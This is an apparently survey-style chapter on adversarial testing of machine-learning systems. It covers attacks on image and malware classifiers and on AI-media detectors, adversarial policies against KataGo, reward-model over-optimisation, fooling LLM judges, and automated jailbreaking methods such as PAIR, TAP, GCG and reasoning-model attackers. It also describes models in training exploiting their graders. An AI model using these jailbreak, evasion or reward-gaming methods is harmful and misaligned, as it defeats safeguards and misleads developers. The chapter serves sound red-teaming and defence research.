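One result, however, seems to favor generator networks. Xiao and colleagues report that, on a defended digit network whose weights were public, AdvGAN lowered accuracy to 88.93% and PGD lowered it to 93.66%. But the PGD run may have been weak. On the contest's other network, which had the same design and training, 100 steps of PGD lowered accuracy to 92.52% with one starting point and 89.62% with 50. By August 2021, searches on individual images had lowered that network's accuracy to 88.00%. AdvGAN did lead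 the contest's black-box table, with 92.76% accuracy.

AdvGAN did much worse against other defences. Xiao and colleagues made adversarial images for undefended networks, then tried them on versions trained to resist attack. Success rates were low, ranging from 5.6% to 29.5%, though they were higher than those of the rival attacks in 14 of 15 comparisons. They acknowledge that this is a weak threat model, since the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

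A generator is most useful when the tester needs many adversarial examples against a fixed target, for instance to add to a training set. Searching on each input separately is better for assessing a claim about robustness.

### Inputs made from scratch

A generator can also produce images from scratch instead of altering existing ones. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, trained a GAN to turn a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into an image of a requested class. They then searched for latent codes that would produce, for example, a picture of a 3 that the target classifier would label as something else. The loss had three terms: one for fooling the target, one for staying near the random starting code so that the results would vary, and one for keeping the image recognisable as a 3 to a separate classifier.

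People have to supply the right label because the attack doesn't start from an original image that would guarantee it. Five paid workers looked at each image, and an attack counted only if the majority saw the intended class.

Two of the targets were digit classifiers with certificates against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The certificates guarantee that such attacks succeed at most 35.0% of the time against one classifier and 5.8% against the other. With white-box access, Song and colleagues succeeded 86.6% and 88.8% of the time. They note that this doesn't break the certificates, which cover only small changes to existing images. Every image in this test fooled the classifier by construction, so the success rate is the share that people recognised as the intended digit. For the digit 1, it was only 48.3% and 57.3%.

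In one of the tests, workers who saw one of these images next to a real digit picked out the artificial one 76.8% of the time. When PGD had a budget large enough to succeed at about the same rate, workers picked out its images 92.9% of the time.

This attack still searches separately for each image. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) removes the search by training the generator itself against the target, so that it can then produce each image in one forward pass. The paper reports a success rate of about 80%. It also reports that adversarial training quickly stopped the attack by Song and colleagues, which uses a fixed generator, but failed against a generator that keeps learning.

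Diffusion models have since replaced GANs as the usual way to generate images. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. An attacker with white-box access can use the target's gradient to shift the image slightly at each step, in the direction that raises the target's loss. The denoising keeps the image realistic, much as the projection in PGD returns a pixel to its permitted range. The images can look far better than those of 2018, but the method loses the speed advantage. With 50 denoising steps and a gradient evaluation at each, a million images need 50 million evaluations of the target and 50 million passes through the diffusion model.

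### Malware that must still run

A photograph can be altered slightly and remain usable, but changing one byte of a program may make it crash. An attack on a malware detector therefore succeeds only if the detector labels the altered file as safe and the malware still works.

The detector also usually converts the program into a list of features before classifying it. A gradient can show which features to change, but there may be no working program with the new features. Biggio's group dealt with this in their attack on PDF detectors by adding keywords but never removing them.

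In *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, Hu and Tan (2017) built a similar rule into a generator called MalGAN. Their detectors classified programs by the system functions they call. The generator could add calls to a program's feature list but couldn't delete any, since the malware might need them. The attacker knew which features the detector used but saw only its verdicts, and trained a surrogate on those verdicts to get a gradient. Hu and Tan report that detection rates fell to almost zero. However, MalGAN changes only the feature list, so someone would still have to add the calls to a real file without breaking it.

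The reinforcement-learning attack that Anderson and colleagues published in 2018 modifies the file itself. An agent applies a series of edits from a set that should leave a Windows program's behaviour unchanged, such as appending unused bytes or renaming a section. It earns a reward when the detector classifies the file as benign. The attack needs no gradients or scores from the detector, and it produces an actual program. It is limited because the edits change only how the file looks before it runs. A detector that monitors what the program does would record the same behaviour as before.

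Some malicious inputs are much less constrained than others. Song and colleagues mention DeepDGA, a GAN that generates domain names, and note that domain names have fewer requirements to meet than images. A tester should therefore ask how much of the input an attacker can change without breaking it, and should run altered files before counting them as successes.

### Synthetic text, images and voices

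A detector of AI-generated media is also a classifier, so the methods in this section apply to it directly. Attackers can change media more freely than malware, because a fake photograph only has to look right and a rewritten essay only has to keep its meaning.

Carlini and Farid attacked a detector of synthetic images in 2020. They scored the detector by the chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image, which was 0.95 before the attack (0.5 would be guessing). With white-box access, flipping the lowest bit of each pixel lowered the score to 0.0005, so the detector almost always rated the real image as more suspicious. An attack made on a surrogate model, with no access to the detector, lowered the score to 0.22. Although the detector is old, the attack did not rely on anything peculiar to it.

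For text, the attacker can use another language model. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025), Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues had a language model rewrite machine-written passages while a detector scored the candidate next words, and they kept the words it rated most human. The guiding detector didn't have to be the one under attack. Using one openly available detector as the guide reduced the share of machine-written text that a range of detectors caught by about 88% on average, with each detector set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written text.

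Voice detectors are vulnerable to the same kind of attack, but a recording may have to pass through a phone line or audio compression, which can remove a faint added signal.

People who make synthetic media can use an even simpler attack if they can run the detector before publishing. They generate samples, which takes almost no effort, until the detector misses one, and then publish that one. If the detector catches 95% of a generator's output and the samples are independent, this takes 20 samples on average. The attack needs no gradient or surrogate, and no query limit applies if the attacker can download the detector.

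## Testing with attackers trained by trial and error

Gradient attacks and generator networks alter one input and check one output. In a game or on a road, an attacker has to act many times in a row and can change what the target sees only through its own actions. Another driver can brake or swerve but can't add noise to your car's camera image. An attacker in this position needs a policy, and reinforcement learning can find one by trial and error.

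The usual method is to freeze the target and train against it. In a two-player game, the next state depends on the current state s, the attacker's action a and the target's action. If the target follows a fixed policy π, its action always comes from π(s), so the attacker can treat the target as part of the environment:

next state = T(s, a, π(s))

The two-player game is now a single-player problem, which standard reinforcement learning can handle. The attacker earns a reward only for beating this particular opponent, so it may learn a strategy that would lose to almost anyone else. Researchers call such a strategy an adversarial policy.

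Many game-playing programs learn by self-play, in which a program plays against current or past copies of itself. This can remove weaknesses that the copies exploit. Idealised versions of self-play reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. If one player's win is always the other's loss, no opponent can exploit a player at such an equilibrium. Training an attacker helps show how far a real program falls short of this. The attacker's win rate is a lower bound on the win rate that the strongest possible opponent could achieve against the program.

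### Simulated football and wrestling

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated humanoid robots that played simple sports: a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper, a runner tries to get past a blocker, or two sumo wrestlers try to stay on their feet. Another team had trained the targets by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attacker could observe the target's actions but not its weights.

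In the running game, an ordinary blocker stopped the target, a runner, 47% of the time, while the trained attacker stopped it 86% of the time. The attacker lay on the ground in a contorted position throughout, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The attacker needed a particular odd posture to win, not just one that the runner had never met. Gleave and colleagues tested this with a blocker that moved at random and one that didn't move at all, and each won less than 1% of the time. In another test, they replaced what the runner saw of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The table gives the share of games that the blocker won.

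| Blocker | Runner sees its opponent | Runner can't see its opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Trained attacker | 86% | 1% |

Blinding the runner made it perform worse against an ordinary blocker but almost completely protected it from the attacker, which had been winning by affecting what the runner saw.

The attacker had less freedom in wrestling, where a player who falls over loses. It learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One target fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents won. The attack also worked much less well when four-legged "ants" replaced the humanoids. The target receives 15 numbers describing an ant opponent's joints and 24 for a humanoid's, so an ant attacker can manipulate fewer of the target's inputs. This fits the arithmetic for images, where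 the damage grows with the number of inputs, but two body types are weak evidence for a general rule.

Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner further against the attacker, whose win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. When they trained a new attacker against the improved runner, it won at least as often as the first one had, by lying on the ground where the runner would trip over it. The defence may still have helped, because the new attacker had to interfere physically instead of just being seen.

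### The attack on KataGo

The robots played clumsily, which could have explained their weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose a much stronger target. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Players may also pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row. The player who controls more of the board wins.

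KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses these outputs to look ahead. The unit of search is a visit, which is roughly one position the program examines before it chooses a move.

Wang and colleagues adapted KataGo's own training method, self-play, in which a program learns from both sides' moves. Their attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because its aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. They also changed the tree search. A program normally uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies, but the attacker used KataGo's network. This requires running that network on any chosen position, which anyone with a copy can do, but it doesn't require reading the network's weights.

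The attacker's network started from random weights and would have lost every game against the full KataGo, so it first played against an early version that used no search. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a later version or to one that searched more. This was possible because KataGo's developers publish networks from its whole training history.

The first attacker needed only 20.4 days of computing on one graphics processor (GPU), or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, while the attacker was ahead on points. The result depends on the scoring rules. Human players would normally agree that the attacker's stray stones inside KataGo's territory were dead and remove them, but the computer rules that KataGo used count them. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing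 while the outcome could still change, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They repeated the attack against this patched version. The second attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It also beat KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
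| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Searching further helps, but ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

The second attacker wins by capturing stones, so the scoring rules don't explain its wins. It lures KataGo into forming a large connected ring around a smaller group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures all of it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply just one move before the capture.

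Wang and colleagues also tested the attacker against people, to rule out that it was simply a better Go player. It lost to amateurs, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. A single ranking of players by strength can't represent these results, so ratings from ordinary games give little warning of such a weakness.

The attacker won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had never trained on. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attacker's method by studying its games. Playing without a computer's help, he then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

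By comparison, The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 after receiving two free stones. He had studied the program for months and said he still couldn't be confident of beating it consistently with that advantage.

### Three defences that failed

Humans can easily learn to avoid the ring trick, so a defence looked feasible. KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. He started 0.08% of its self-play games from such positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network, even when that network used only 32 visits. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training against patched networks, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 visits.

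In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others by training new attackers against each one.

| Defence | New attacker's method | KataGo-style target's search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | "Gift" of two stones | 512 visits | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 network) | Larger ring | 65,536 visits | 56% |
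| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a fresh attacker | 512 visits | 81% |
| Vision transformer network | Ring | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The search settings differ, so the win rates can't be used to rank the defences. The December 2023 network already plays at a superhuman level with 64 visits.

The first defence, training on ring positions, left the December 2023 network open to an unrelated attack. In that attack, the target needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. Training this attacker took 6% as much computing as training the target. A ring attacker also won 65% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, puts the ring attacker's win rate at 27% at 65,536 visits.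 Wu added positions from both attackers to KataGo's training in February 2024. The May 2024 network then lost most of its games to an attacker that built larger, oblong rings.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the target and training the attacker for nine rounds. In each round, the target played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The final target lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had trained on. The last attacker, which it had not yet trained against, won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits, and its training had used 26% as much computing as the target's. A fresh attacker, trained without access to any of the earlier rounds, won 81% at 512 visits for less than 5% of the target's computing. At 4,096 visits that attacker won only 4%, so the nine rounds did make attacks more expensive.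 (Training attacker and defender together has a fuller treatment later, under training the system against its attacker.)

The third defence was a new network design. KataGo and its rivals use convolutional networks, which build up a picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which would fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of top professionals but still lost 78% of games to a retrained ring attacker. Even the original attacker, which loses to amateurs, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits without retraining. Convolution is therefore not the cause of the weakness, or at least not the only one.

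Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. Wu gave a more detailed explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Rings seldom appear when KataGo plays itself, so it has little data on them, and what it learns about ordinary fights doesn't carry over well. Ring positions also vary greatly, for instance in the size of the ring, the stones inside it and the empty points around it. Once an attacker is winning by exploiting one or two weak spots, its training doesn't reward it for finding more. A patch then fixes those spots but leaves many others. In Wu's account, the gift attack exploits a separate blind spot only two or three moves deep, which is why extra search fixes it more easily.

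The account predicts that defending against a fixed attack and finding a new one should both be easy, as they were in all the Go experiments. In the nine-round defence, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the target to resist them, so faster ways of finding varied attacks would help the defender. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which searches for game situations in which a trained policy errs, without having to train an attacker.

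Training against a varied group of opponents may work better than self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained attackers against frozen policies for a fighting game. The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against one baseline, but policies trained against a population of opponents were harder to exploit. Human testers could still beat the trained policies fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment.

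No published test shows that a top Go program has since become immune to ring attacks. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the former world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream in August 2026 that people could beat the best programs by deliberately playing in a strange, weak-looking style first found with the help of a weak AI. His remark came without game records, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments.

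This kind of test can give false alarms outside two-sided contests. For example, if two cooks share a score for preparing meals together, an attacker rewarded for a low score can refuse to cook. The target then looks fragile although it has done nothing wrong. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) presents a method that prevents such self-sabotage while still finding real faults in trained policies.

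### When the model in training exploits its grader

The same search can happen when nobody intends an attack. To train a language-model assistant, developers often collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant to get high scores from the reward model.

The reward model is in the same position as the frozen KataGo. The assistant can improve its score by giving better answers or by finding answers that the reward model overrates, and training rewards both in the same way. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates the risk of exploitation as high for this kind of training. It rates the risk as low to medium for training a model to imitate examples, where fooling a grader brings no reward. These ratings are subjective judgements.

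The result is over-optimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as a regime in which raising the score lowers the true quality. Measuring it requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and trained smaller reward models on the rest. Then they optimised answers against the small models and tracked the large model's scores for those answers.

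The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. Gao and colleagues fitted the true quality of the chosen answer with the curve

quality = d(a − bd)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model, and quality is measured from the original model's average. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

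d = √( ln n − (n − 1)/n )

The formula for d comes from a short calculation. Let u be the share of the original model's answers that score below the chosen answer. For a single random answer, every value of u from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For the best of n answers, the probability density of u is nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) over the chosen answers. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

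Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25, values invented here to give round numbers:

| Answers generated (n) | Distance (d) | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 1 million | 3.58 | 0.38 |

True quality peaks at d = a/(2b), which here is d = 2, or n near 148. At a million answers, more than half of the gain is lost, and at about 24 million the chosen answer would be no better than a random one. The reward model's own score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady progress.

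Gao and colleagues chose the shape of the curve from data up to n = 1,000, then checked it with a new experiment up to n = 60,000, where it held. The figures beyond that are extrapolation. For reinforcement learning, a slightly different curve fitted better:

quality = d(a − b ln d)

with its own values of a and b. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model for the same gain, so the same d doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under the two methods.

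Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, and a reward model that learned to give them higher scores would keep doing so long after the extra words stopped helping. Random errors in the grader can't explain the fall. If the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of true quality on average, so quality would keep rising with the score.

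Their experiment uses the large reward model as a stand-in for people, so it leaves out the mistakes people make when they prefer an answer that merely looks good. It also leaves out deliberate manipulation of the grader, which they thought the language models of 2022 were too weak to carry out. A more capable model might not follow the smooth curve, so developers should be careful about using the curve to decide how much optimisation is safe today.

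### Hardening reward models and judges

In these experiments, reward models held up better when they were larger or trained on more data, but below about 2,000 comparisons more data made almost no difference. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of data. A developer therefore can't use their results to calculate how many comparisons a given amount of optimisation requires.

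A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, this had about the same effect on true quality as stopping early, though they warn that the result may depend on their training settings. Collecting fresh human comparisons and retraining the reward model during training should help more. If the distance d is split into k equal rounds and a and b stay the same, the fitted curve for reinforcement learning gives an extra bd ln k of quality, or about 1.39bd for four rounds. Gao and colleagues derived this from the curve and didn't test it.

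The same problem occurs in methods that train the assistant directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

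In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin and colleagues applied the approach used on KataGo to graders. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find poor answers that a reward model scored highly. They identified these answers by checking where other reward models disagreed with the score, and added them to the reward model's training data as bad examples. They report that assistants trained on the improved reward model exploited it less. In *reWordBench* (2025), Wu and colleagues tested whether reward models give stable scores when someone rewords an input without changing its meaning. Accuracy often dropped sharply, but training the reward models to score paraphrases similarly restored some of it.

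Developers also use language models as judges, giving them an answer and instructions for grading it. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng and colleagues fooled such judges with a "model" that returned the same fixed text to every question. The text answered none of the questions, but they had optimised it to exploit the judge's instructions. It achieved an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used test with an automatic judge.

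Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that several leading models, even when given a correct answer to compare against, sometimes accepted a single punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase as a correct solution. A model in training can produce such a response by chance, and reinforcement learning will then make it more frequent. Zhao and colleagues retrained a judge on thousands of answers cut off after their opening words, all labelled wrong, and it then rejected nearly all the empty responses in their test. But the test used a fixed list of such responses, and KataGo's first patch also worked against the attacker it was trained on. A stronger test would freeze the retrained judge and train a new attacker against it.

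## Testing with language models and agents

A language model can attack another through conversation alone, without access to the target's weights. In most tests of this kind, the attacker proposes an input, a program sends it to the target, a judge scores the reply, and the attacker revises the input based on the score and tries again. The judge is usually also a language model, with written grading instructions.

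### From test questions to search trees

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues used one language model to write test questions for another, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier trained to recognise offensive text flagged tens of thousands of the chatbot's answers. In the simplest version, the question-writing model got no feedback on which questions had worked. When the team trained it by reinforcement learning on the classifier's scores, its questions drew offensive answers more often but became less varied.

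PAIR, a method by Chao and colleagues, adds the revision step without any training. The attacker starts with instructions that describe the task. After each attempt, it receives the target's reply and the judge's feedback, then writes a new version. TAP, by Mehrotra and colleagues, turns this single line of revisions into a tree. The attacker writes several variants of each attempt, and a judge discards off-topic ones before they reach the target. The target answers the rest, and only the best-scoring branches continue. Crescendo spreads the attack over one long conversation that starts harmlessly and escalates.

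In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran these three methods and a fourth, PAP, which rewrites requests using persuasion techniques. With the same number of queries, TAP succeeded most often overall, but Crescendo and PAP did better against the more robust targets. A tester who picks a method by its average success rate may therefore pick the wrong one for a well-defended system.

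Attackers succeed much more often when they can revise their attacks. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, presents 21 scenarios in which an attacker gets several rounds against an agent that doesn't remember the earlier ones. The attacker's first message alone succeeded between 0% and 1% of the time.

### Training the attacker

Reinforcement learning stores what worked in the attacker's weights, whereas a prompted attacker retains nothing after its conversation ends. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), AdvAgent trains a model to write prompts against web agents whose weights it can't see, and two later systems, RLHammer and PISmith, use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to fine-tune a language model against a target agent. OpenAI's GPT-Red is another attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

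GRPO has the attacker write a group of attempts at the same task and compares each reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds and earns a reward of 1, its advantage is about 2.6, and each failure's is about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attacker doesn't improve. When only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds against a target, about 0.8% of groups of eight contain a success. Training against a strong target is therefore likely to stall at the start unless the tester gives partial credit for near misses or begins with a weaker target, as Wang and colleagues did with early versions of KataGo.

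Trained attackers have the same weakness as generator networks. Panfilov and colleagues note that attackers trained to jailbreak one target often do poorly against newer ones.

### Searching for suffixes with gradients

A tester who has the target's weights can use gradients, but image methods such as PGD don't carry over directly because they make small changes to pixel values, and a word can't be changed by a small amount. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) instead uses the gradient only to identify candidate replacements.

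The tester appends a suffix x to a request and chooses a target text t, such as the opening words of a compliant answer. The search tries to lower the loss

L(x) = − Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | request, x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

which is small when the model is likely to produce exactly that text. To get a gradient, GCG represents each suffix token as a list with one entry per token in the vocabulary, all zeros except for a single 1. The gradient with respect to this list estimates how the loss would change if any other token stood in that position. For a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, one backward pass gives estimates for 640,000 possible replacements.

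The estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and replacing a token is a large change. GCG therefore samples a few hundred of the promising replacements, runs the target on each, keeps the one with the lowest loss and repeats the process. *Claudini* (2026) counts more than 30 methods derived from GCG. Some refine the replacement step. Others let each position hold a blend of tokens during the search and later convert each blend to a single token, and a few don't use gradients.

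The suffixes usually look like gibberish. A filter that flags improbable text can detect them easily, as Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) point out in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*. Attacks written by a language model read like ordinary prose, so this filter is little use against them.

### What the score can hide

The success rate of a looping attacker depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. If each attempt works with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N works is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 5%, that chance rises to 72% with 25 attempts. Attempts in a loop aren't independent, since each builds on the last, but a success rate still means little without the number of attempts.

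Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two fixed attackers and changed only the judge inside the loop, to separate the judge's effect from the attacker's. A better judge was more likely to pick out the attacker's strongest prompt, so the success rate of the top-ranked prompt rose. But the share of requests for which at least one of the 25 attempts worked hardly changed. A tester who can check every attempt afterwards can therefore use a weaker judge during the search.

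The judge that decides the final result must be accurate, because its mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts. If it wrongly counted 2% of harmless replies as harmful, it would report at least one success in 25 independent attempts against a perfectly safe target about 40% of the time. A real attacker makes this worse by optimising the judge's score, just as a model in training exploits its reward model. The attacker may end up with replies that sound compliant but contain nothing usable, or that answer a milder question than the one in the test. Panfilov and colleagues scored all replies with a separate judge not used in the attack. For agents with a precisely stated goal, a program can often replace the judge.

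The attacker can also end up using only one kind of attack, as the Go attackers did, so 500 successes may all come from the same fault. One remedy is to keep an archive sorted by type of attack, so that a new attack competes only with others of its type. A tester can also fix the fault and run the attacker again to check for others.

### The gap in ability

Panfilov and colleagues studied what happens when the target model is more capable than the attacker. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 targets in all, on 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set. Models with safety training often refuse to act as attackers, so they first fine-tuned 22 open models to stop refusing. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, and counted a request as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked.

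An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its exam score, but its success against a given target fell sharply once the target's score exceeded its own. Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores on the exam's social-science questions than on its science and engineering questions, perhaps because jailbreaking a model draws on the same skills as persuading a person. The evidence for that explanation is weak, since a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure persuasion and a capable model tends to score well on everything.

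The second trend gives a scaling curve. The logit of a proportion p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of its odds. The gap between attacker and target is the difference between the logits of their exam scores:

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

and the predicted success rate follows from

logit(success rate) = kδ + b

The median fit across targets had k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. Put in odds, this means that doubling the attacker's odds of answering an exam question correctly multiplies its odds of a successful jailbreak by about 3.3. The strongest attacker in the study scored about 0.62, for which the median curve gives these values:

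| Target's exam score | Gap (δ) | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 68% |
| 0.62 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.80 | −0.90 | 9% |
| 0.90 | −1.71 | 2% |

A curve fitted only to Qwen2.5, a family of open models, also predicted the results against closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. This is good evidence that the relationship is not limited to a few models.

However, four early Llama models resisted attack far better than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the reason is the models' safety training, which also made the Llama 2 models refuse some harmless requests. Safety training can evidently move a model well off the curve, which describes models given the usual amount of it.

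The exam is also a poor measure of capability near the top of its range. A rise from 0.98 to 0.99 changes the logit by 0.70, as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.67, so a few mislabelled questions could considerably shift the predictions for the strongest models. Panfilov and colleagues nevertheless used the curve to forecast that human attackers, to whom they assigned a score of 0.898, will become less effective as models improve. This forecast assumes that an exam score predicts a person's skill at jailbreaking, which nobody has shown.

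### Reasoning models as attackers

Reasoning models work through a problem in a hidden scratchpad before they answer, so an attacker can plan a conversation without showing its plan to the target. Hagendorff and colleagues gave four such models a single page of instructions and no further guidance. For each of 70 harmful requests in seven categories, each attacker held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets, opening with a greeting. The target saw only the attacker's messages, never the original request. Three language models scored each of the target's replies from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

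The headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests reached the maximum score in at least one combination of attacker and target. Results for single models vary greatly. The table gives the share of the 70 requests that reached the maximum at least once.

| Attacker, against any target | Share | Target, against any attacker | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
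| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | GPT-4o | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | o4-mini | 34% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

Even these figures count the best of many tries. Among individual replies, the share with the maximum score ranged from 2.3% for drugs to 7.9% for cybercrime. The higher best-of-many figures are relevant to someone who wants one harmful answer and can keep trying, but they don't measure the chance that a typical attack on a typical model succeeds.

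The judges also added uncertainty. In the preprint of the same work, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) report that the judges' scores rose and fell together closely, but Cohen's kappa, a stricter measure of agreement, averaged only 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The attackers mostly used flattery and claims of an educational purpose, and their instructions had suggested many of these tactics. After a success, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually stopped asking, while Grok 3 Mini pressed for more detail. Qwen3 235B often revealed its plan in the conversation or got confused about its role and began defending the target.

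Hagendorff and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they gave the requests directly to the targets, whose average harm score was below 0.5, so the conversations clearly mattered. In the second, they used DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering, as the attacker on a random subset of the requests. Only four of 900 replies reached the maximum harm score, and they concluded that reasoning is essential. But the average score in this control was 0.885, higher than the 0.55 that Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, achieved on the full set. With only one non-reasoning attacker and such a wide range of scores among the reasoning ones, the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of other differences between models.

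*Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment* (Nathanson, Matuszek and Williams, 2026) adapted this design to study model size, using about 6,000 exchanges of up to five turns between models with 0.6 billion to 120 billion parameters. The average harm score for a pair rose with the logarithm of the attacker's size divided by the target's, with a correlation of 0.51. This agrees in direction with the results of Panfilov and colleagues, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between pairs. Size is a cruder measure of ability than an exam, since a recent small model can outperform an older large one. Nathanson and colleagues warn that larger models differ from smaller ones in their data and safety training, so the correlation doesn't show that size is the cause.

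They left the attackers' refusals in place, and about 22% of the exchanges dropped out because the attacker declined to take part. Attackers with higher refusal rates elicited much less harm (a correlation of −0.93). This tendency to refuse protects the target only until someone removes it. Panfilov and colleagues did so in 22 models by fine-tuning them on about 1,500 examples, which anyone with the weights of an open model could do.

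### Agents that write attack algorithms

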